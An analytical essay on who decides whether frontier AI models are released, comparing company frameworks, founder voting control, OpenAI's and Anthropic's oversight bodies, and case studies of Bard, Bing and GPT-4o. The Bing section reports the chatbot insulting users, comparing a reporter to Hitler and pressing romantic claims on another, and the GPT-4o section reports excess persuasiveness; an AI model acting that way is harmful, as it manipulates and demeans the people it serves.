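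In its 2026 update on responsible AI, Google names Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. The forum has a veto if a release can't go ahead without its approval. Whether this amounts to expert or executive control depends on its members. If they are safety researchers, the arrangement is close to what supporters of expert control want, but if they are product managers, the decision stays with the people who have the most to gain from a launch.

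Google also has an AGI (artificial general intelligence) Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and board members of its parent company, Alphabet. The council involves directors in discussions about AI that they might otherwise leave to managers. Google describes it as complementing the launch forums, which does not imply a power to overrule them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, criticises the framework's new governance section as thin and finds that the company still relies on its own judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

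### Senior managers at Meta and Microsoft

Under version 1.1 of Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, the company planned a model, evaluated it and reduced its risks before deciding whether to go ahead. Findings at any stage could go to a central review involving senior decision-makers. At the end, a leadership team used the experts' evidence to decide whether to ask for more tests, require stronger safeguards, or accept the risk and approve the release.

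Meta's thresholds depended on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Meta could therefore discount any help that attackers already got from a rival's model, which made some releases easier to approve. At Anthropic, a decision that relied heavily on such an argument would need the approval of the board and the trust.

In April 2026 Meta replaced this document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, so the leadership team's role may have changed. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new version as significantly more rigorous and announces a safety report for the model Muse Spark.

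Microsoft, which shared a Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI, published its own *Frontier Governance Framework* in February 2025. Staff submit their assessments with a recommendation for deployment. They must argue that they have reduced the model's risk to low or medium and that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. This clearly separates expert advice from the executives' decision to accept risk, although letting executives delegate that decision weakens accountability, as it does at OpenAI.

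Microsoft's staff have considerable influence through the risk ratings they give. On the scale quoted in METR's comparison of company policies, a model is a medium risk if it gives "some assistance" to an expert developing a known chemical or biological weapon, and a high risk if it gives "a meaningful uplift" to someone with moderate skills. An assessor who chooses between these descriptions may in effect determine whether the executives ever receive a recommendation to deploy.

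### Numerical limits at xAI

xAI tries to leave less room for such judgments by setting limits such as the one on answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions. In its 2025 *Risk Management Framework*, the company also planned to appoint "risk owners" to take responsibility for reducing particular dangers, such as cyberattacks. An owner of this kind has a clear duty, but a duty to reduce a risk isn't the same as the authority to stop a launch.

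A fixed limit could block the release of a model that fails a test without anyone having to veto it. But someone still has to decide whether the test result is reliable, and resist pressure to change the limit when a model fails. METR found conditions for halting deployment in the policies of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. It included all of these except xAI's among the policies with conditions for halting development.

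The table compares the five companies. A dash means that none of the evidence above answers the question.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | Microsoft | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Subject-matter experts on staff | Company staff | Company staff | Company staff | Company staff |
| Who recommends | Experts draft the Risk Report, and other staff comment | — | — | Staff, in a recommendation for deployment | — |
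| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Launch Review forum | Leadership team, under the framework that Meta replaced in 2026 | Executive officers for AI governance, or their delegates | — |
| Who appoints the assessors | Not specified for staff; the company selects outside reviewers with the trust's approval | — | — | — | — |
| Who can override | No general procedure in the policy; board and trust must approve if the case depends heavily on marginal risk | — | — | — | — |
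| What is published | Redacted Risk Reports, system cards and some outside reviews | Framework and an update on responsible AI | Framework and a safety report for Muse Spark | Framework | Framework |

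## Founder control and the boards meant to check it

In most large companies, shareholders elect the board, and the board can dismiss the chief executive. If a chief executive released a dangerous model, the directors could reverse the decision and appoint someone more careful. At several frontier developers this check is weak, because the founders control the votes that elect the board or because the company could hardly survive without them.

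### How founders keep the last word

Founders usually keep control through a class of shares with extra votes. The figures in the table below come from Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), SpaceX's *S-1/A* and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX is included because it bought xAI.

| Company | Founders' share of the votes | Who could outvote them |
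|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, 60.8% | Nobody |
| Alphabet, owner of Google DeepMind | Larry Page, 27.4%; Sergey Brin, 25.3% | Nobody if they agree; the other shareholders plus one of them if they don't |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Elon Musk, about 81.1% from one class of shares alone | Nobody |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders together, 50.1% on general matters | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), but only in electing a majority of the directors |

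Zuckerberg's Class B shares carry ten votes each, and the Class A shares that most investors own carry one. He controls about 341.8 million of the 342.4 million Class B shares, and there are 2,196 million Class A shares. His share of the votes is therefore

(10 × 341.8) / (2,196 + 10 × 342.4) ≈ 60.8%,

although he controls only about 13.5% of all the shares.

Musk also cannot be removed from his posts at SpaceX without his consent, because he controls the votes of its Class B shares. Fortune (2026) describes a letter in which investors objected that only holders of those shares can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. Alphabet's founders, Page and Brin, no longer run the company. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has less than 1% of the votes, so the founders could overrule the executives who approve Google's releases.

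Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI, had no such shares in 2023. The nonprofit's directors could dismiss him, and they did that November. His power came from employees and investors who were willing to follow him out of the company. That kind of power doesn't appear in any filing, and a board may not learn how much of it a founder has until the board tries to act.

### Why founders might decide better

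Defenders of founder control argue that it lets a company sacrifice short-term profit. Suppose that delaying a model for two months would cost $3 billion in revenue this quarter but lower the chance of a $500 billion loss by two percentage points. That reduction in risk is worth $10 billion to a long-term owner. A fund manager whose clients check the results every three months may notice only the missing $3 billion, but a founder with a majority of the votes can ignore the fund manager.

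Meta's board makes this argument for its own share structure, and says that all its directors except Zuckerberg are independent. Anthropic gave its founders extra votes shortly before it sold shares to the public. The votes were meant to help insulate the founders from pressure by outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. In the filing, Anthropic described the co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story on KSL.

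Some founders also understand the technology better than a hired manager would. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was an AI researcher before he co-founded the company, and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, is a scientist. Such founders are both technical experts and executives. Like the co-founders who have served as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, they can read the evidence themselves.

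When one person estimates the danger of a release and another decides whether to accept it, the first has to persuade the second, and weak reasoning may come to light. A scientist-founder who does both can skip that step. Colleagues may also hesitate to contradict a founder who is their employer and a famous researcher.

### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Extra votes protect a founder's decisions whether they are careful or reckless. A pension plan run by NorthStar Asset Management proposed that Meta move to one vote per share within seven years. It said 88% of outside shareholders had backed the idea in 2025. If every shareholder voted, 88% of the votes Zuckerberg doesn't control would be about 34% of the total, so he could defeat the proposal alone.

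NorthStar also saw a failure of governance in October 2025, when Meta's market value fell by $214 billion amid alarm over its AI spending. A defender of founder control could reply that founders should be able to ignore such short-term reactions. Later profits might show who was right about the spending, but they would be of little help in deciding whether Zuckerberg should control releases. Meta's board cites studies finding that companies with several classes of shares perform well, but those studies don't measure the harm from a dangerous release, which falls mostly on people who own no shares.

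Giving each share one vote wouldn't necessarily make releases safer, because investors who wanted faster growth could use their new votes to push for earlier launches. Critics of founder control have a better argument for a body that can refuse a release and depends on neither the founder nor the share price than they do for equal voting rights.

### What a board needs in order to stop a release

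A board can stop a dangerous release only if its directors learn of the release in time, understand the evidence, have the legal power to intervene, and are willing to use that power.

Suppose each of these four conditions is 90% likely. If they are independent, the board will stop about 66% of the releases it should stop (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). If the directors hear about only one release in five, the figure drops to about 15% (0.2 × 0.9³). Giving that board perfect legal power would raise it only to 16%. The conditions aren't really independent, since directors who distrust their chief executive may both ask for more information and be readier to act. Still, a reform that strengthens a board's formal powers may achieve little if the directors don't know what the company is about to do.

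### OpenAI's board and the dismissal of Sam Altman

Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, was a director of OpenAI when it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In May 2024 she told the podcast *The TED AI Show* that the board had no advance notice and learned of the launch on Twitter. She also said Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it almost impossible for them to know how well those processes worked. Altman said he disagreed with her recollection of events.

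OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and ChatGPT used a model from a family that outside developers could already access. Management may therefore not have thought the launch important enough to report to the board. If so, the people the board was supposed to check were deciding which launches it heard about, which doesn't help the case for the board's oversight.

The journalist Keach Hagey described two further episodes in *The Wall Street Journal* in March 2025. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that OpenAI's joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one. Later, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need the joint board's review. Murati asked the company's top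 lawyer, who said he hadn't told Altman that.

Hagey's account suggests that OpenAI's safeguards depended on someone checking what the chief executive had said, though it doesn't show that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous. Altman may have misunderstood the lawyer, but requiring written confirmation would have caught the mistake either way.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, put together a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct for the independent directors. In October 2025, he testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, that he hadn't verified some of what she told him, and that he now saw how important first-hand knowledge was. He thought the board had rushed its decision because it was inexperienced. His testimony bears indirectly on release decisions, because directors who had no reliable reports of their own had to rely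 on what dissatisfied executives gave them, with little time to check it.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman. The other two were Altman himself and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The four said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who wanted to join him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to accept. Many also had money at stake in an upcoming share sale that valued the company at $86 billion. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back, and Toner, Sutskever and a third director, Tasha McCauley, left the board.

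The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Sam Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board. In March 2024 OpenAI reported the firm's conclusion that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The crisis was therefore not a failed attempt to block a dangerous model. But trust still affects safety, because directors can't judge any release if they can't rely on what they are told about safety reviews.

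OpenAI's directors had the legal power to act and were willing to use it, but they lacked good information. They also lost the support of the staff, partly because they never explained themselves. Dismissing the chief executive was the most drastic remedy available, and it put the whole company at risk. An order to hold one model until the joint board had reviewed it would have delayed the release by a few weeks, and few employees would resign over that.

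Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit and that governments need to regulate AI companies. The episode partly supports their argument, because employees and investors, as well as the chief executive, had reasons to resist the board.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, at first with Altman as a member. In September 2024 OpenAI reorganised it as an independent committee with the power to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the only director to have stayed on after the 2023 crisis; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman,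 a former general counsel of Sony. Together they could assess technical, security and legal questions, although only Kolter was a specialist in AI.

The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the change, and they set conditions for not doing so. The conditions are in Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

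- The committee belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit, which appoints and can remove the company's directors.
- It can require safeguards, or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the model out.
- Its chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all meetings of the company's board and receives whatever safety information that board receives.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider the financial interests of shareholders.

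The second condition matters because the Preparedness Framework lets the chief executive overrule the staff advisory group on whether safeguards are sufficient. The committee can stop the release because it judges the risk differently, without having to show that the chief executive broke any rule.

The fourth condition changes how much risk directors should accept. In the earlier example, the company would accept a 10% chance of disaster because it bore only part of the loss, while society's limit was 1%. A director who considers only humanity's interests should use the 1% limit. But that director could still believe that humanity needs the product, and a company's directors may find that easy to believe.

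Delaware describes the committee's power as the authority to halt a release, while California also requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The difference matters when the committee is busy or badly informed, because a model that needs approval waits until the members have considered it, whereas one they can only halt is released unless they act. The memorandum doesn't specify whether each release needs approval and leaves the details to the contract, which OpenAI must send to the attorney general but doesn't have to publish.

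Information remains a weak point because Kolter is entitled to see what the company's directors see, and in November 2022 they saw nothing. A stronger condition would have required management to notify the committee a fixed number of days before every release.

The attorneys general have some means of enforcing these arrangements. Under the California memorandum, OpenAI must give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* notes that members of the nonprofit's board must check in with the attorneys general twice a year, and senior members of the company must do so every quarter. Those meetings could reveal that the committee had become inactive, if the officials ask the right questions.

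Critics disagree about how much the conditions achieved. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the campaigner Robert Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman is arguably a counterexample, though a weak one because the board had to reverse it. In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain judged the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original plan, which would have removed the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

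The public does not know whether the committee has ever stopped a release. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 because the committee's proceedings are confidential. If the committee never objects, it may be timid, or management may be holding back weak models before they reach it. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, so the second explanation is possible. Outsiders would need to know how often the committee had asked for changes to tell which explanation is right.

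### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's equivalent of the nonprofit is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. The trust holds special Class T stock, which has no economic value but lets the trustees elect directors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the number of directors they could elect was to grow over time. The trustees can now elect a majority of the board, and they can also remove those directors.

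A trust with the right to elect most of a board may not have a majority in practice. Shortly before the share sale, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) counted seven seats on the board. The trust had four of them but had filled only three. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, the president; and an investors' representative. If the two groups had disagreed, the vote would have been tied at three each, and the chief executive had the power to break ties. Dario Amodei could therefore have won a vote on releasing a model against every director the trust had elected. Filling the vacancy would have given the trust's directors a majority, but all four would still have had to vote together to block a release.

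Anthropic finished selling shares to the public on 20 November 2026. It sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), or about $93.5 billion worth. The new investors have little say because, under the S-1, the founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Shareholders don't normally vote on individual releases, so the trust's majority on the board matters more for those decisions than the founders' voting control.

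The trust has no general right to stop a model's release. It can replace directors, but that is slow when a launch may be days away. In 2026 it gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, which gives the trustees more information but little more control. They vote on whether to go ahead only when the case for release depends heavily on marginal risk.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. KSL reports that the board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither made his career in AI. Narasimhan's experience partly makes up for this, because running a drug company involves deciding whether safety evidence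 is good enough. But the trustees and the committee will depend on outside reviewers to notice when a technical report is wrong.

The founders also influence who joins the board. Because the trust controls a majority of seats, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under the stock exchange's rules. That status, meant for companies with a dominant owner, exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, so an executive helps select the people who oversee executives.

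Anthropic's directors also have a looser duty than OpenAI's. They must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company, and its public purpose, whereas OpenAI's directors must disregard shareholders' financial interests on safety questions. An Anthropic director could therefore weigh lost revenue against a safety concern when deciding whether to release a model, which an OpenAI director may not do.

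Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust. Anthropic has created another class of stock that lets employees vote on certain limited matters. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders can't see exactly how easily others could change or dissolve the trust. Some power over the trust is reasonable, because trustees can make mistakes and nobody elects them. But in 2023, OpenAI's staff enabled its chief executive to defeat the board by threatening to resign. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's staff and founders could defeat the trust just by voting.

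Once most of the founders have left and the Class F share has disappeared, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. Replacing the board quickly would then be hard, both for an outsider who wanted to take over the company and relax its safety policy and for shareholders who thought the board had become careless. The trust, which can remove the directors it elects, would be the main body able to act between elections.

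## Chatbot launches of 2022 and 2023 that went ahead over internal objections

In early 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine and Google released a rival called Bard. These are two of the best-documented cases of a developer overruling its own reviewers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had yet published a policy on catastrophic risk. The reviewers mostly feared bad advice and disturbing replies, which are far less serious than the disasters such policies cover. But enough time has passed to compare the reviewers' warnings with what happened.

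### How ChatGPT changed the cost of waiting

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. No internal safety objection to the launch appears to be on record. The known misgivings came from Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, and were about its timing. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Business Today (2023) summarised, OpenAI gave Microsoft a few weeks' notice. Some Microsoft employees worried that ChatGPT would take attention away from the chatbot they were building.

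The lack of a recorded objection is weak evidence that OpenAI's safety staff approved of releasing ChatGPT, because they may not have been asked. By Toner's account, management hadn't even told the directors. The 2023 magazine profile *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?* reports that Altman had no regrets about the release and considered it a public service.

Google had done much of the research behind such systems but had not yet built a consumer chatbot into its products, partly out of caution. In December 2022 Google's leaders declared a "code red" and became willing to take more risk, according to *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report published in Insurance Journal and based on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former employees. Employees said the leaders thought the public might forgive a product's faults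 if Google called it an experiment.

ChatGPT's success could change a rival's decision about releasing its own chatbot without making that chatbot any safer. In the earlier example, a company that gained 1 from a release and stood to lose 10 from a disaster would accept a probability of harm of up to 10%. Suppose ChatGPT's success doubled the gain from a prompt launch to 2, and people now expected chatbots to make mistakes, so the company would lose only 5 from a bad launch. It would then accept a probability of harm of up to 2/5, or 40%, although the danger to users was the same.

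### Google's Bard

Google asked employees to test Bard shortly before the launch. One called the chatbot "a pathological liar". Another found that it regularly gave instructions for landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February 2023 an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

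The responsible innovation group, which checked products against the company's AI principles, made the formal objection. In March, members of the group submitted a risk evaluation in which they said Bard could cause harm and wasn't ready. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Jen Gennai, who led the group, overruled them. *The New York Times* reported that two reviewers had advised against the release and that Gennai had altered their risk assessment.

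Gennai said the decision wasn't hers alone. By her account, she added to the reviewers' list of potential risks and sent the resulting analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. Those leaders then approved "a limited experimental launch" with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

The two accounts could both be true, because a manager can lengthen a list of risks and still soften the conclusion that a product should wait. It matters most whether the senior leaders saw that conclusion. If they did, they knowingly rejected a recommendation, as executives at most developers are entitled to do. If they didn't, they approved a launch without knowing that the company's reviewers opposed it. Google could have avoided this doubt by sending the leaders both the original evaluation and Gennai's version.

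Google had also begun to relax its standards before the reviewers reported. It scored products' readiness in several categories, and in a December meeting Gennai suggested compromises to speed up releases. Products would still need 100% on child safety, but she thought 80% or 85% might be enough on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. Lowering a standard openly in advance is more honest than ignoring it on launch day, but this proposal came from the head of the group meant to enforce the standard, soon after the company's leaders had asked for speed.

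Google's reviewers had little power to resist. Insurance Journal quotes two employees who said that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, apart from sensitive subjects such as biometrics and some work for cloud customers. Safety and ethics staff said the company had told them not to get in the way of generative AI tools. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority. Some employees thought the company had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

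Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March 2023, with a waiting list. Fortune (2023) reported that Google limited how much users could interact with it, as a precaution. According to a review in Fortune (2023), an Associated Press reporter then had a long conversation with Bard and saw none of the disturbing behaviour that Bing's chatbot had shown the month before. Bard did make factual mistakes, including one in a public demonstration in February that Google's staff often discussed, an employee told Fortune (2023).

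### Microsoft's Bing chatbot and the test in India

*The New York Times* reported that ethicists and other employees at Microsoft had warned in 2022 that the technology behind a planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. OpenAI, which supplied the model, advised Microsoft to move more slowly. It warned that the chatbot used an early version of GPT-4 that needed more training, and that reducing inaccurate or bizarre responses would take time.

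The two companies had already set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review such risks in powerful models before their first release or use in a product. Microsoft described the process to the British government in 2023. A model that reaches certain capability thresholds triggers a review. Staff from both companies then document how they have identified, measured and reduced the risks, and include the results of simulated attacks on the model. Microsoft separately reviews the finished product, when it can also test filters and other safeguards.

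In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 with users of a new version of Bing in India before the board had approved it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, made the test public in June 2024. Microsoft denied his account. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported the denial and advised readers not to expect jaw-dropping allegations. Microsoft then acknowledged the test.

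Altman hadn't told OpenAI's directors about the India test, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Keach Hagey's reporting. In August 2024, two members of the US Congress asked OpenAI for a flowchart showing who could veto a release and when someone could overrule them (Warren and Trahan, 2024). The India test shows that such a chart might not be enough, because a review board's veto has no effect if a product team gives the model to users without asking the board.

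Calling a release a test also makes it easier to skip a review. Microsoft called the Indian trial a test and the February launch a preview. Google called Bard an experiment, and OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview. These terms suggest that the important decision is still to come, even though members of the public are already using the product. A stricter rule would require approval before anyone outside the company could use a new model, whatever the company called the release.

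David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified in 2026 about the allegation that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. According to Piedmont Exedra, he said a board could not accept that conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer, and he assumed their version of the facts was true. But his reasoning is sound, because someone who skips a review doesn't know whether the model is safe and may release an unsafe one next time.

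The tests in India produced useful evidence that Microsoft's managers missed. Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* reports that on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT appeared, a user in India complained on a Microsoft forum about a misbehaving chatbot called "Sidney" (Microsoft's code name for it was Sydney). Semafor found a post saying that the chatbot had told a user she was "irrelevant and doomed", and another user asking Microsoft to remove it or fix it completely. The customer service representative who answered one of the complaints didn't seem to know which product it was about.

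Microsoft had been testing chat features in India with several models since late 2020, so the complaints may not have concerned GPT-4, but they described the behaviour that embarrassed the company three months later. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, wrote after the launch that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

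Microsoft launched the chatbot to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. The company's president, Brad Smith, said that researchers, engineers and policy experts had thoroughly assessed the technology. Within days, the chatbot compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler. Fortune (2023) described a conversation in which it told Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* that it loved him and that he wasn't happily married.

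After the first week, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or in a tone Microsoft hadn't intended. One cause was that very long sessions confused the model. Parakhin explained that it lost track of who had said what, so if a user was arguing, it continued the argument. Microsoft soon limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day. Its *The new Bing & Edge* update said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five exchanges, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

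### Comparing the warnings with the results

| Predicted harm | What happened | How easily the company could fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or dangerous advice from Bard | Factual errors occurred, but the accounts above report no injuries | Disclaimers were quick to add, but better accuracy depended on better models |
| Inaccurate answers from Bing | Errors continued for months | Links to sources let users check some answers |
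| Bizarre replies from Bing | Hostile conversations appeared within days | A limit on conversation length helped quickly, but restoring long conversations took months |
| Disinformation and weaker critical thinking | It is hard to trace such changes to one chatbot | No quick remedy was available |

The reviewers and testers were right about much of what the chatbots would do, but there is weaker evidence that they were right about how much harm would follow. This fits Kahneman and Klein's observation that people can be expert at one part of their work and much less so at another. A user who asked how to land a plane was probably not flying one, so a bad answer was unlikely to cause a crash. The lack of a reported injury from a scuba diving answer doesn't prove that nobody was hurt, because an investigator might never learn that a chatbot had given the advice.

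The absence of a visible disaster is also only weak evidence that the executives were right. Suppose one person thought each of the two launches had a 10% chance of causing serious harm, and another thought the chance was 1%. If the launches were independent, the first person would see an 81% chance that neither caused serious harm, and the second would see a 98% chance. An observer who had thought the two estimates equally plausible should now lower the probability of the 10% estimate being right from 50% to about 45%.

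The limit on the length of Bing's conversations was the executives' best example of an easy correction. It stopped most of the trouble and affected few users, but it only kept people from reaching the conditions in which the model failed. Business Today reported in June 2023 that Microsoft had needed several months of work before users could again have long conversations without unexpected outbursts, and that the chatbot still often gave wrong answers.

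### Learning from public use

Microsoft's executives defended the launch as a way to find faults that testing would miss. NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, as saying, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." Parakhin said the company had learned about the problem with long conversations only recently, because most people asked between one and three questions. Microsoft had built an automated system to provoke the chatbot, but Parakhin found it less creative than real users. The public also found uses that Microsoft hadn't fully foreseen, such as social entertainment.

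Public release can reveal rare problems that a small group of testers is likely to miss. If a chatbot behaves dangerously in one conversation out of 10,000, and 50 testers each have 20 conversations with it, there is about a 10% chance that any of them will see the problem (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). A million conversations with the public would produce about 100 examples. Some Google employees similarly argued for getting new technology to the public quickly and improving it with feedback.

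Users in India had already reported that Microsoft's chatbot could insult people, so the company didn't need a worldwide launch to learn this. It also had evidence that people would provoke a public chatbot. In 2016 it released one on Twitter and withdrew it in less than 24 hours, after it began using racist slurs. Learning from the public is therefore a stronger defence of a launch when faults are rare or unforeseen than when the company could have found them in its own records. Before a launch, executives could write down what they hope to learn from the public and why a smaller trial wouldn't show it.

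Reviewers can also answer that learning from mistakes works only while the mistakes are reversible. The total harm is roughly the number of failures before the company fixes the fault, multiplied by the harm from each. If 100 people a day had a hostile conversation and the fix took ten days, the result would be 1,000 unpleasant conversations, which Microsoft could reasonably accept. If the model sometimes helped people make a pathogen, even one failure might cause unacceptable harm.

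NYU Stern preferred that companies keep future products in the lab until they had fully tested them and made them safe. Taken literally, that could prevent any release, since no amount of testing finds every fault. Releasing a model in stages is a compromise between holding it back and releasing it to everyone at once. Both Bard and the new Bing started with limited access, which reduced the number of people exposed to faults while the companies looked for them.

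OpenAI has a general policy of releasing models to learn from their use, which it calls iterative deployment. When it restated the policy in 2025, its former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, praised most of the statement but accused the company of rewriting the history of its 2019 model GPT-2 (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages over several months, starting with a small version, because it worried about misuse. A company can therefore learn from public use while holding back its most capable version until it understands the risks better.

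*AI Safety Can't Wait*, which Microsoft published in December 2026, calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before developers release them. Microsoft therefore no longer thinks a developer's own tests, followed by corrections after release, are enough for these models. This doesn't necessarily contradict its defence of the Bing launch, because the possible harms are much greater than they were in 2023.

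### Why overruled objections are easier to find

Publicly known cases may overstate how often executives overrule their experts. Employees may want the public to know when management ignores their warnings, but they have little reason to call a journalist when a warning stops a launch. The company also has little reason to advertise that it nearly released a dangerous product. Suppose reviewers object to 20 launches, and executives follow their advice 12 times and overrule them eight times. If four of the overruled objections leak but only one of the accepted ones does, the public will hear of five cases. Executives will seem to have overruled their experts 80% of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

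Journalists also have more reason to investigate after something goes wrong. The complaints from India attracted attention because Bing later behaved badly in front of reporters. If the launch had gone smoothly, few people would have searched old forum posts for warnings that turned out to be wrong. The public record therefore probably makes reviewers look more accurate, and executives less willing to listen, than they are.

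Employees whose objections are overruled also face other pressures to keep them secret. Warren and Trahan cited agreements under which departing OpenAI employees could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI said in 2024 that it would stop using these agreements. They also observed that employees seemed to have raised safety concerns publicly only after a product's release. A warning that reaches the press a year later can help outsiders judge the company, but it can't change the decision to release the product.

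Warnings that companies heeded occasionally become public. In September, IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reported that OpenAI had cancelled a planned release because of test results. On the same day, Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) described warnings that the company had not followed. Google's caution before ChatGPT is another example. The company kept its chatbot technology out of consumer products for years, and much of what outsiders know about that caution comes from employees who spoke to Bloomberg after Google had abandoned it.

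## Releases made, delayed and cancelled from 2024 to 2026

By 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic both had written policies on catastrophic risk, so their technical staff had formal tests to run before a launch. Bard's reviewers had lacked such tests. Executives still chose the launch dates, and at OpenAI this soon led to complaints.

### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text, on 13 May 2024. Two months later, *The Washington Post* reported that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the new tests for catastrophic risk through in a single week so that the company could launch on the date its leaders had chosen. One person told the newspaper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and that "we basically failed at the process."

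A spokesperson replied that OpenAI hadn't cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams. More than 100 outside testers, with backgrounds in 29 countries, had access to successive versions of the model for several months before launch, according to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The accounts of rushed and lengthy testing could both be true if outsiders spent months looking for faults while staff had only the last week for the formal tests.

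*The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2024 that OpenAI staff had no time to double-check their work on GPT-4o, and that a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's standards allowed. In its own August report on the model, OpenAI rated the persuasion risk as medium, the highest rating that still allowed a release.

A short deadline makes a clean test result weaker evidence that a model is safe. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has a serious fault. If four weeks of testing would find 90% of such faults, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.2%. If one week would find only half of them, it lowers the chance to about 1%. Executives would read "no fault found" in both cases, though a serious fault would be five times as likely after the shorter test.

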